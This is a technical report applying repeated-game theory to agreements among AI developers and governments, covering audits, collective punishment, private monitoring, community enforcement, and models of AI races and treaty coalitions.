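The proof divides time into blocks whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − δ). Each member has an account that goes up after a good audit and down after a bad one, with the changes set to average zero if the member complies. The balance at the end of each block is settled by treating the member better or worse in the next one. Over a long block, good and bad luck largely cancel, so the balance is small enough to settle this way.

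Unusual luck occasionally takes a member's account to its limit. The agreement can then no longer reward or punish that member, so the member stops complying for the rest of the block, and all the others have to change their behaviour too. The probability that this happens to a given member falls exponentially as η/(1 − δ) rises. The probability that it happens to at least one member is at most N times as large, so η/(1 − δ) has to grow with ln N to keep it small. Each account depends only on audits of its own member, because otherwise one member could gain by pushing another's account to the limit.

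The method behind the 1994 folk theorem doesn't do nearly as well in large groups. It makes small adjustments to every member's future payoffs at once, and with enough members these add up to a large total change. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that it would require a discount rate inversely proportional to N, the number of members, so a group a thousand times larger would need a discount rate a thousand times smaller.

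Their theorem requires errors in the findings on different members to be independent. They don't know whether it holds without that condition. The theorem would not cover an inspectorate that measures the computation used in a data centre shared by two developers.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's results for random audits, cooperation fails if (1 − δ)N/C is very large, and random audits make it possible if the same quantity multiplied by ln N is very small. These two conditions differ little in how the required information grows with N, but they differ widely in how much information a group of a given size needs. With a noise level of 0.25, a δ of 0.9, a breach gain of 0.2 and a sanction of at most 9, a group must audit at least one member in about 22 each period. Each audit yields at most one bit, while the theorem on what monitoring can deter requires only one bit per 1,250 members.

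### Punishing everyone together

The results are far worse for collective punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky study co-linear equilibria (called team equilibria in their February 2026 draft), in which any change in one member's prospects changes all the others' in a fixed proportion. The end of a treaty and Green and Porter's price wars both fit this definition. So do agreements in which some members suffer more than others, and even a group split into two blocs, one of which gains whenever the other loses.

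When all members are punished alike, the best such scheme is what the paper calls a tail test, which counts the members with bad outcomes and punishes everyone if there are too many. Knowing which members had bad outcomes doesn't help, because the punishment depends only on how many did. The theorem on collective punishment therefore doesn't involve C, and it holds even if the monitors see every outcome perfectly.

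The threshold is hard to set. Suppose each complying member has a 10 percent chance of a bad outcome by accident. A group of 100 then has 10 bad outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the agreement ends whenever there are 15 or more, it has a 7.3 percent chance of ending each period when everyone complies and an 11.2 percent chance when one member breaches. With a breach gain of 0.2, this agreement is worth 0.63 per period by the previous section's formula for the cost of false alarms, compared with 1 under perfect monitoring. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, while a higher one would leave a single breach with so little effect on the chance of ending that members would need more patience to be deterred.

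In the notation of the previous section, *p* is the probability of collapse when everyone complies and *q* the probability when one member breaches. If the agreement ends for good whenever the group fails the test, it deters a breach when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *g* / [ (*q* − *p*) − *gp* ]

The table uses the best threshold for each group size, with the same noise level of 0.1 and breach gain of 0.2.

| Members | Bad outcomes expected by accident | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Best value per period at δ = 0.9 | Best value per period at δ = 0.99 |
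|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.998 | restraint fails | restraint fails |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | restraint fails | restraint fails |

Collective punishment works well for ten members. It also works for a hundred, but at these levels of patience it wastes between a fifth and a third of the agreement's value. Greater patience reduces the waste here because the members can choose a higher threshold. It did not in the previous section, where the alarm's quality was fixed.

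With 10,000 members, the best threshold is about 1,225 bad outcomes, which bad luck alone would produce about once in six trillion periods. One member's breach changes that probability so little that deterring it would require a future worth some 300 trillion periods to the members.

The speed of the decline follows from the variation in accidental bad outcomes. Their number has a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)N), so the threshold has to be more standard deviations above the mean as N grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this distance must rise at least in proportion to √N. The probability of reaching the threshold then falls exponentially with N, so the punishment has to grow exponentially to compensate. Since no player can lose more than the value of its whole future, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow at nearly that rate too.

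A sufficiently patient group could still sustain cooperation if accidents were rare enough, by punishing everyone only when every member has a bad outcome. With a noise level of 0.1, even ten honest members would all have bad outcomes in the same period only once in ten billion periods. But no real organisation plans that far ahead, and Sugaya and Wolitzky regard the theorem as a practical impossibility result for large groups.

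An inspectorate that sees all 10,000 outcomes every period cannot sustain restraint among members with a δ of 0.99 if its only response is to punish everyone. One that randomly audits a few percent of the members may be able to if it penalises only those whose audits turn out badly. The theory therefore implies that when information is scarce, inspectors of a large group should check a few members properly rather than hold everyone responsible because they can't tell who cheated.

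Sugaya and Wolitzky present this as a new prediction that experiments have not yet tested. They point to large groups that already work this way, including the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers. It monitors its members' sales and can fine a producer or impound its syrup. The federation has government backing, so it shows that targeted sanctions can work at that scale when someone has the legal power to impose them.

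### When members compete for a single prize

The model keeps the range of payoffs, ū, fixed as the group grows, which suits a danger all the members share. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's public goods example, each member's payoff is the fraction of members that contribute, minus a fixed amount if it contributes itself. However many members there are, the agreement can make each one better or worse off, so the folk theorem applies to groups of any size.

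The theorem is much less useful when members compete for a market that goes to whoever offers the lowest price. If the market grows in proportion to the number of firms, so does the gain from undercutting the others even once. That gain then has no upper bound, so the theorem doesn't apply.

If the market stays the same size as more firms join, the theorem still applies but eventually covers no outcomes. It guarantees only outcomes that leave some margin for raising or lowering every member's payoff. If the prize is worth 1 per period and the margin is 0.05, each firm must have at least 0.05 to lose and room to gain another 0.05, which is possible for at most ten firms. The same obstacle arose under perfect monitoring in the fixed-prize case at the start of the report. Better audits don't remove it, because each member's share of the prize is too small to outweigh the temptation to take all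 of it.

All these results also assume that every member responds to incentives and that the game continues after a breach. If a breach has a 30 percent chance of winning the race, and a winner can ignore its rivals, sanctions can affect a cheat only 70 percent of the time. The sanction of 5 in the audit example would have to rise to about 7 to make up for that, and higher to offset the value of winning. If a breach is certain to win, no later sanction can deter it, and inspectors would have to catch it before it succeeds.

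## Theory: when each party sees something different

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs but can't agree on an inspection body, so each relies on its own spies. Besides being noisy, such private monitoring can leave the two governments with different evidence. If one sees signs of a breach and retaliates, the other may not have seen those signs and may mistake the retaliation for the first breach.

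### Why a simple threat unravels

Suppose two parties each get 1 per period if both comply and 0 if both breach. A party that breaches alone gets 1.5, and the other loses 0.5. Each party sees a private signal about the other. The signal is bad 5 percent of the time if the other complied and 90 percent if it breached, and the two parties' errors are independent. Both have a δ of 0.9. Each agrees to comply until it sees a bad signal and to breach forever afterwards.

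Suppose party A sees a bad signal after the first period. The rule told B to comply in that period, so if A believes that B follows the rule, the signal must be a false alarm. There is a 95 percent chance that B saw a good signal about A and is still complying. If A retaliates as agreed, B will probably notice and stop complying too, so A can expect a total of about 1.6 from then on, compared with about 5.3 if it ignores the signal and keeps complying.

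A therefore ignores the signal, and B would do the same in its place. But if neither acts on bad signals, either can breach in the first period without being punished, so the agreement collapses. The firms in Green and Porter's model also know that a low price is a false alarm, but each joins the price war because it expects the others to. A doesn't expect B to stop complying, because only A saw the signal. If the two parties tended to see bad signals at the same time, A would expect B to stop complying anyway, and the threat of punishment might remain credible.

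### Reporting what each party saw

The parties could announce their signals, provided they have no reason to lie. A party will hide a bad signal if reporting it would end an agreement it values, and will invent one if it stands to collect a fine. In 1998, Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, got around this by ensuring that each party's own prospects don't depend on what it reports. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the same approach.

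Suppose three developers, A, B and C, face the same fine of 5 and the same error rates as in the earlier example, where an inspectorate issues separate findings. A reports on B, and any fine B pays goes to C. B reports on C, whose fines go to A, and C reports on A, whose fines go to B. Each report moves money only between the other two developers, so nobody gains by lying, and the agreement is again worth 1 per period.

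But nobody gains by telling the truth either. If A benefits even slightly when B pays a fine, A will accuse B regardless of what it saw. Rival AI developers probably would benefit from each other's penalties, especially if a penalized developer received a smaller share of the permitted computation.

Kandori and Matsushima's folk theorem for three or more parties requires that the parties be very patient and that, for any two of them, the remaining parties' signals distinguish a breach by one from a breach by the other. With only two parties, no third party can receive the fine, so penalties destroy value. In both 1998 papers, the parties reduce this loss by reporting only at long intervals, which requires even more patience.

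Naghizadeh and Liu apply Kandori and Matsushima's theorem to their model of firms that promise to tell each other about security breaches. Even without a rating system, sufficiently patient firms can keep disclosing breaches if they use a shared platform to report their beliefs about one another's honesty.

Talk can also reveal breaches that no party could detect from its own signal. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed this in 2016 for firms that can secretly cut their prices. Each firm sees only its own sales. When all firms charge the agreed price, their sales rise and fall together, but when one secretly cuts its price, they no longer do.

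Suppose two firms agree on a price. While both keep to it, each has high sales half the time, and their sales match 95 percent of the time. If one cuts its price, their sales match only half the time, and its rival's chance of low sales rises from 50 to 55 percent. A firm that sees only its own sales therefore learns almost nothing about whether its rival has cut its price. But if both firms announce their sales at the same moment and treat a mismatch as an alarm, the alarm sounds 5 percent of the time when both comply and 50 percent of the time after a price cut. By the earlier formula for public alarms, the agreement is then worth 0.94 per period if the gain from a breach is 0.5.

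The firms also have a reason to be truthful. A firm that has complied can best avoid a mismatch by announcing its true sales, whereas one that has cheated can't tell what its rival will announce. Talk helps here because the signals are closely linked when everyone complies and less so after a breach. If the signals were independent in both cases, comparing them would reveal nothing extra. (Real cartels have exchanged sales figures too.)

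### Cooperating without talk

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a solution in 2002 that needs no communication. Each party behaves so that the other is always indifferent between complying and breaching. It then doesn't matter what a party believes about the other's signals.

In the two-party example, complying always costs a party 0.5, whatever the other does, and benefits the other by 1.5. Suppose B always complies after a good signal about A and complies with probability *r* after a bad one. By complying, A lowers the chance of a bad signal by 0.85. That raises the chance that B complies next period by 0.85 × (1 − *r*), so A is indifferent when

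0.5 = 0.9 × 0.85 × (1 − *r*) × 1.5

The solution is *r* = 0.56. If both parties comply at first and then follow this rule, the agreement is worth 0.97 per period, as much as the best collective punishment could achieve with a public alarm of the same quality. It works for any δ of at least 0.39.

The weakness is that B is indifferent between complying and not complying after a bad signal. It has no positive reason to comply exactly 56 percent of the time, and a slight preference either way would break the equilibrium. B also has to know A's payoffs and patience to calculate the right probability. As in the public case, noise destroys some of the value of cooperation, so Ely and Välimäki's folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma requires nearly perfect signals.

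Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended the result in 2006 to other games and any number of players, again with nearly perfect signals. They divide time into long blocks. At the start of each block, every player privately decides whether to treat one other player well or badly, and the choice affects only that other player's payoff. Players need to be indifferent only when they make this choice, so during the block they can strictly prefer to follow their strategies.

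Takuo Sugaya's general folk theorem, published in 2022, allows signals to be very noisy. It holds for almost any pattern of private signals, as long as each player can receive enough different ones, and it doesn't require players to talk or use a public lottery. Players communicate through their actions instead, complying or breaching according to a prearranged code. Under a treaty, governments would have to commit breaches at prearranged times to tell their partners what their spies had seen. The theorem also requires δ to be close enough to 1 that this messaging takes up a negligible part of the game. Nobody would draft a treaty this way, but the theorem shows that private monitoring doesn't make cooperation impossible in principle.

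### Punishing on behalf of strangers

In larger groups, each member misses most breaches. Models of community enforcement usually pair members at random each period, and each member sees only what its partner did. A treaty could work like this if each year every government inspected one other, chosen at random.

If only the victim of a breach retaliates, a cheater has little to fear in a large group, because the two may not meet again for a long time. The threat is stronger if the news spreads and others also retaliate. The number of members who know about a breach can at most double each period, so the news takes at least log₂ N periods to reach all N members.

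The table uses the payoffs from the two-party example. In the last column, news of the cheating spreads as fast as possible. The cheat keeps cheating until everyone has heard, and then nobody cooperates with it again.

| Members | Average periods until the same two meet again | Lowest δ if only the victim retaliates | Fewest periods for news to reach everyone | Lowest δ if everyone then retaliates |
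|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.82 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.98 | 7 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.998 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 0.9998 | 14 | 0.92 |

Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 showed that even anonymous players can pass on news of a breach by breaching themselves. Anyone who meets a cheat starts breaching against everyone, and so do that player's later partners, until cooperation collapses. In Kandori's version, a player who sees the first breach may prefer to keep cooperating to delay the collapse, unless a player loses enough by being cheated. Ellison dealt with this by softening the punishment with a public lottery. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that the threat of this spread can sustain cooperation if (1 − δ) × ln N is small enough. If it is very large, cooperation fails however the players pass on the news.

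In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove a full folk theorem for anonymous strangers without records or communication. The theorem covers almost any game and allows for some pairs meeting more often than others.

Contagion is still a collective punishment, so accidents can set it off. Ellison's equilibrium withstands accidents if they are rare enough for the group's size. If the accident rate stays fixed while the group grows, contagion no longer sustains cooperation.

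*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) compares a very large community to fixed pairs of partners. Honest partnerships sometimes fail by accident, and partners can see each other's past successes and failures. A player whose partnership fails may lose everyone's trust, and anyone who later meets that player will have a failed partnership too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky exclude equilibria in which two partners could switch to an outcome they both prefer.

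With a breach gain of 0.2 and a 20 percent accident rate, fixed pairs can achieve 0.95 of the value of full cooperation, and the community can achieve 0.87. At a 40 percent accident rate, fixed pairs can achieve 0.87 and the community 0.58. Above about 44 percent, the community can't cooperate at all, although fixed pairs still can. Letting players refuse to deal with a distrusted partner, without the refusal counting as a failure on their own record, stops the contagion and raises the community's value at a 40 percent accident rate from 0.58 to 0.75.

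### A few members who always breach

The contagion models above assume that every member responds to incentives. Ellison warned that a single "crazy" player who always breached would ruin contagion. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove a much broader result for anonymous players. Players are anonymous when each one's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, so the group can't treat one member worse than another that behaves the same way.

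Each member may turn out to be a bad apple, who breaches in every period whatever the consequences. The theorem also requires that anyone who breaches earns more in that period than anyone who complies, by at least some margin *c*. Finally, the group must consider *n* and *n* + 1 bad apples about equally likely.

Suppose a rational member copies a bad apple from the first period on. The group then looks exactly as it would if it had one more bad apple. Let Δ be the largest amount by which one extra bad apple changes the probability of any event. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, copying a bad apple earns what bad apples earn, to within Δ. In equilibrium copying can't pay, so bad apples can't earn more than rational members by more than Δ. But they earn at least *c* more whenever rational members comply, so rational members can't comply often. Allowing for the possibility that there are no bad apples,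 the exact bound is

share of the time that rational members comply ≤ Δ × (1 + *c*)/*c*

With random pairing and the payoffs used above, *c* is about 0.25 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of being a bad apple, rational members can comply at most 63 percent of the time in a group of 1,000, 20 percent in a group of 10,000 and 6 percent in a group of 100,000. In a group of 100, the bound does not limit how often they can comply.

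The bound doesn't depend on δ or the quality of monitoring, so it holds even if members are extremely patient and see everything. The same reasoning shows that total profits in a standard cartel model fall towards zero as the number of firms grows, if some firms may be unaware of the cartel and compete. But the result depends on uncertainty about the number of bad apples. If everyone knew there were exactly ten, the others could detect an eleventh member that always breached, and the theorem would no longer limit cooperation.

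*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* leaves open whether knowing who breached would help. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, show that it helps only if the group can make a member who breaches worse off than the average member. Members in this model have identities, but the game still treats them symmetrically. Cooperation fails in large groups if breaching is "population dominant", meaning that a member who breaches always earns more than the group's average, by an amount proportional to the share of members who don't breach. This result again requires smooth uncertainty about the number of bad apples.

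One of their examples is a project that benefits everyone, where members can pay those who contribute. Bad apples enjoy the project without contributing or paying, so they do better than average, and in a large group nearly everyone ends up copying them. Rewards from members therefore fail, even though members can direct them at particular contributors. Compulsory fines on those who don't contribute can work, because they can leave a non-contributor worse off than average. Rewards can also work if they come from a wealthy outsider who everyone knows is not a bad apple. A government might impose such fines on AI developers or offer them such rewards.

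Both theorems assume that payoffs stay within fixed limits as the group grows. The earlier shared-safety case doesn't fit, because each member's benefit from everyone else's restraint grows with N. Suppose there are 1,000 members, each with a 1 percent chance of being a bad apple, who can all see how many breach and who end the agreement if more than 20 do. A rational member that copied a bad apple would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of tipping the count over the limit, but would lose nearly 1,000 per period if it did. Restraint can survive because the expected loss, about 1.7 in each later period, exceeds the gain of 0.5.

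### Gossip and shared records

When members know their partners' identities, they can cooperate with honest partners and refuse to cooperate with bad apples. This works without communication if the same two members meet often enough. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation without communication fails if (1 − δ) × N is very large. Other members would then have to punish on the victim's behalf, but each member can pass on only one bit per period, by complying or breaching. Reporting on N members therefore takes a number of periods proportional to N, so punishment comes too late to deter anyone.

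With a δ of 0.9, a breach gain of 0.5 and a 10 percent chance that any given member is a bad apple, their bound starts to limit cooperation at about 1,460 members. In a group of 100,000, rational members can comply at most 12 percent of the time.

Members can solve this problem by talking to each other. In the simplest scheme, each member keeps a blacklist of those it believes have breached against an honest partner. Partners exchange lists when they meet, and members breach only against those on their list. News of who cheated then reaches everyone in a number of periods proportional to ln N, so cooperation becomes possible again when (1 − δ) × ln N is small.

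This scheme is only approximately an equilibrium. A member that believed nearly everyone was a bad apple would have little future cooperation to lose, so it would gain by breaching even against honest partners. Sugaya and Wolitzky's exact version is far more complicated. Members attach to each piece of news a list of everyone who passed it on, and they trust news about Carol only if her name is not on the list.

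The messages have to be long enough to cover a fixed fraction of the members. This is feasible, since a yes-or-no entry for each of 10,000 members takes little more than a kilobyte. False reports are a bigger worry. The model's bad apples are selfish but not malicious, and Sugaya and Wolitzky note that little is known about how well such institutions would withstand malicious reporting.

A shared record, such as an inspectorate's public register of findings on each developer, would remove much of this difficulty. Every member would see the same entry at the same time, so none would have to guess what the others knew or wait for the news to spread. But the register would also have to show why a member breached, because if it listed only each member's actions, a member that breached to punish a cheat would look like a cheat itself.

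*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that records based on both partners' actions can support any outcome that leaves members better off than the worst the others could impose on them, while records based only on a member's own actions support fewer outcomes.

*Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows how demanding the second case is. In equilibria where each player strictly prefers to follow its strategy, cooperation is impossible if players can erase their records, or if a breach gains more against a partner that complies than against one that breaches. A technology race may well meet the latter condition, since cheating probably gains a developer a bigger lead when its rivals have held back.

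A register doesn't overcome the bad-apples theorems unless the group can also use it to make cheats worse off than average. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky study whether the members should carry out the penalties themselves or leave them to specialised enforcers, who need incentives of their own. If the enforcers are effective enough, cooperation works best when they alone punish a breach, and only once, while the other members keep cooperating with the offender. The threat that the community will stop cooperating then disciplines the enforcers.

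## Models of technology races and self-enforcing agreements

The results so far assume that the game continues after a breach and the other players can respond. The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a race to superintelligence is different, because at some level of capability the leader pulls so far ahead that its rivals give up. The post concludes that the folk theorem fails, since the theorem supposedly requires some chance that the game continues forever.

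The theorem doesn't require that. Suppose the race ends with probability *h* after each period, for reasons the parties don't control, and they get nothing afterwards. The effective discount factor is then δ(1 − *h*). With the payoffs used at the start of the report (3 for joint restraint, 5 for a lone breach and 1 after a collapse), restraint holds if δ(1 − *h*) is at least 0.5. Parties with a δ of 0.9 can therefore sustain restraint with an *h* of up to 44 percent, at which the race lasts little more than two periods on average. But restraint fails if they know which period will be the last. Nobody would have a reason to comply in that period, so nobody would in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

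The number of holdouts can affect whether the parties can sustain restraint here, even though the number of parties does not. If each holdout has an independent 1 percent chance of winning in any period, the same parties can sustain restraint alongside 58 holdouts but not 59. In the contest for a fixed prize, a δ of 0.95 could support a group of up to 20, but an *h* of 10 percent reduces that limit to 6.

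The post's better point is in a footnote: the race ends because a player chooses to win it. Suppose a breach wins outright with probability *w*, and winning is worth *W* at the time of the breach. Suppose also that the others can leave an unsuccessful cheat with nothing. If joint restraint pays *c* per period and a lone breach pays *d*, breaching is still worthwhile when

*d* + *wW* > *c*/(1 − δ(1 − *h*))

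With the payoffs above, a δ of 0.9 and an *h* of 10 percent, the right-hand side is 15.8. If winning is worth 100, restraint fails once a breach has more than about an 11 percent chance of winning. The number of parties doesn't change this threshold, because N isn't in the condition. The agreement can survive only if inspectors reduce *w* by catching breaches early, or if winning is worth less than it seems.

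Winning might well be worth less, since the winner's own AI could destroy it. In the comments, the post's author accepted that this would turn the prize into a lottery. If a breach wins one time in five, and a winner that loses control of its AI gets nothing, restraint is possible only if the chance of losing control is at least 46 percent. A reader replied that a pause gives developers time to reduce that danger, so they have reason to wait. But the reader acknowledged that the temptation to cheat would return as AI became safer to build, so a successful pause may make the agreement harder to keep.

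### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that is run only once. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

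The parameter µ determines how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When µ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by giving up some safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting safety slightly, by ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

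1 − µ/(*en*)

or zero if µ is at least *en*. Risk rises with the number of teams because each is less likely to win, and so bears less of the cost of its own carelessness.

The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 4 and *e* = 1, where *e* = 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
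|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

When corner-cutting matters more (µ = 1), five teams cause a disaster at least 80 percent of the time, whatever they know. Lower enmity reduces the risk considerably, and with *e* at 0.5 and µ at 4, the three figures for five teams drop to 0, 4 and 27 percent.

More teams can make the race safer when each knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. In that case, only low-capability teams cut corners on safety, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams.

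Information raises the risk because teams can see when the race is close. If everyone's capability is known, the leader needs only enough safety margin to discourage the second team from gambling, and the closer that team is, the less safety the leader can maintain. The average gap between the top two teams shrinks as more teams join.

Better monitoring has the opposite effect in repeated games because it reveals what each party did, and the others can punish cheating in later rounds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams instead learn how strong their rivals are before they choose, and nobody can respond to the choice afterwards. An inspectorate would ideally publish who complied without revealing who is ahead. This may be difficult in practice, since the size of a secret training run is evidence of both a breach and a lead.

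### How the number of developers enters newer models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has labs choose a speed instead of a level of safety. Each decides once what share of its computation to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

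N*r* + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a rule that binds all the labs, *r* alone is enough. The first term grows with N because a lab's own delay removes only 1/N of the hazard, and the second grows with N because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

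In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The fifth lab makes no difference because four already spend as much on research as the model allows. Under a binding common rule, the chance with three labs is 6 percent, so in this model such a rule lowers the risk much more than cutting the number of labs from five to two. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set κ so that three labs would race at the speed it describes, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The effect of N also depends on how the labs' hazards combine. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead of a share of a fixed total, labs may race less hard as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

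*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

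Researchers have also turned such races into games for people and language models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a race that lasted at least five rounds and then ended with probability 0.2 after each further round. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. Earlier researchers had studied idealised AI races with evolutionary models, in which players copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best one, and found that incentives and regulation can change how common unsafe development is.

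*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company game of this kind to N companies, played by language models. In each round, a company moves one step safely, at a cost, or one and a half steps unsafely, at the risk of a later setback. The leader at the end takes the prize, and tied leaders share it. A company that breaks an N-way tie gains 1 − 1/N of the prize, which is half of it with two companies and nine tenths with ten. When there are already many companies, adding another barely increases the incentive to break the tie.

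### Races in which rivals can respond

In Gan's model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', each developer chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's.

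In the simplest case, the disaster has a constant hazard rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The firms can sustain a pace that matches safety research if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits when both firms race. Racing is also self-enforcing if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α, the extra growth for a firm that races whatever its rival does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, if λ is below 0.5, the firms can only race. Between 0.5 and 1 they may settle into either racing or restraint, and above 1 unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. The risk of a disaster that ends the game can therefore support restraint, if the firms believe it is high enough.

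Delays in seeing a rival's progress make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before the other responds. With those profit figures and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay at which restraint is sustainable falls by about two thirds when λ drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

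Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), covers firms that can stop developing but not restart. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, no firm develops past a certain limit. A firm that stops at the limit knows that the others will see it and stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms because each can reason about what happens as fewer remain active, down to the last one, which prefers to stop. It requires every firm to know that all the others are rational, which is a strong assumption when there are a hundred firms.

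When each firm is slow to detect that the other has stopped, the two may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection isn't always better, because it can tempt a firm that doubts its rival's rationality to wait for the rival to stop first.

### Agreements that nobody has to join

None of these models lets a developer stay outside an agreement and still benefit from the safety that other developers' restraint provides. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies this problem for countries that share a natural resource, and finds that agreements can achieve little when many countries share it. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a version of the analysis that needs only arithmetic.

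Each country that restrains itself bears a cost and gives every country, itself included, a smaller benefit. Countries first decide whether to sign. The *k* signatories then decide together whether to restrain, and outsiders never do. The signatories gain by restraining if

*k* > cost / benefit

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is the size of the stable coalition. If a member leaves, the rest no longer gain from restraint and abandon it, so the member that left is worse off. If an outsider joins, it bears the full burden of restraint and gets only one more unit of benefit, so it stays out.

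In Barrett's example with five countries, each country that restrains itself bears a cost of 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. The stable coalition has two members. Each gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, while each of the three outsiders gets 6. If all five restrained themselves, each would get 11.

The next table applies the same condition to a hundred countries with a benefit of 1. Its first row uses the payoffs from the shared-safety case at the start of the report.

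| Cost of restraint | Stable coalition | Each country's gain if all 100 restrain | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 98.5 | 2% |
| 20.5 | 21 | 79.5 | 21% |
| 50.5 | 51 | 49.5 | 51% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% |

Coalitions are large only where cooperation achieves little. A member stays because the others would abandon restraint if it left, and they would do that only if restraint barely benefited them. When the joint gains are large, the remaining members keep restraining themselves after one leaves, so the departing member loses little by leaving.

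This seems to clash with the earlier result that a hundred parties in the shared-safety case need hardly any patience, but that result relied on a threat to abandon the agreement forever after one breach. If a cheat instead makes amends by restraining itself alone for one period, each of the other ninety-nine gets 1 in that period. Each could get 98.5 by forgiving the cheat at once, so they will do that if they can renegotiate. Barrett shows that full cooperation survives renegotiation only if N is at most 1 + cost/benefit, which here means two countries, however patient they are.

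How worrying this is depends on two assumptions. The first is that the countries are identical, whereas in AI a coalition of two might include most of the world's frontier developers. The second is that members can punish only by giving up restraint, which hurts everyone.

Barrett also argues that an agreement that deters countries from leaving will deter cheating without further enforcement, because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. This assumes that everyone can see who is restraining themselves. A member that cheats secretly gets an outsider's advantage without provoking a response. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, observes that models usually examine either who joins or who complies, and take the other for granted.

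### Entry thresholds and penalties for outsiders

A treaty can specify that it takes effect only once a set number of countries have joined. In the five-country example with a threshold of five, a country that stays out gets 0 instead of the 11 it would get by joining, so all five join. But if one country did stay out, the other four could each gain 8 by signing a new treaty without it. A country that expects this will stay out and get 12. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their thresholds require, and suspects that the thresholds mainly help countries coordinate.

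Penalties on outsiders are more promising. In the same example, a country that stays out saves the cost of 4 and loses the benefit of 3 from its own restraint, for a net gain of 1. Any penalty above 1 would therefore make it join, no matter how many countries there are.

Suppose instead that each member can impose a penalty of only 0.05 on a non-member, perhaps by refusing to trade. The total penalty for staying out grows as others sign, and joining becomes the better choice once there are more than 20 members. The difficulty is reaching that number, after which everyone else is better off joining too. *Earth stewardship* describes this as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, and cites the threat of trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

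Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips or cloud computing to outsiders. They would lose those sales, and the refusal might not deter a holdout that expected to win the race soon.

### When developers breach together

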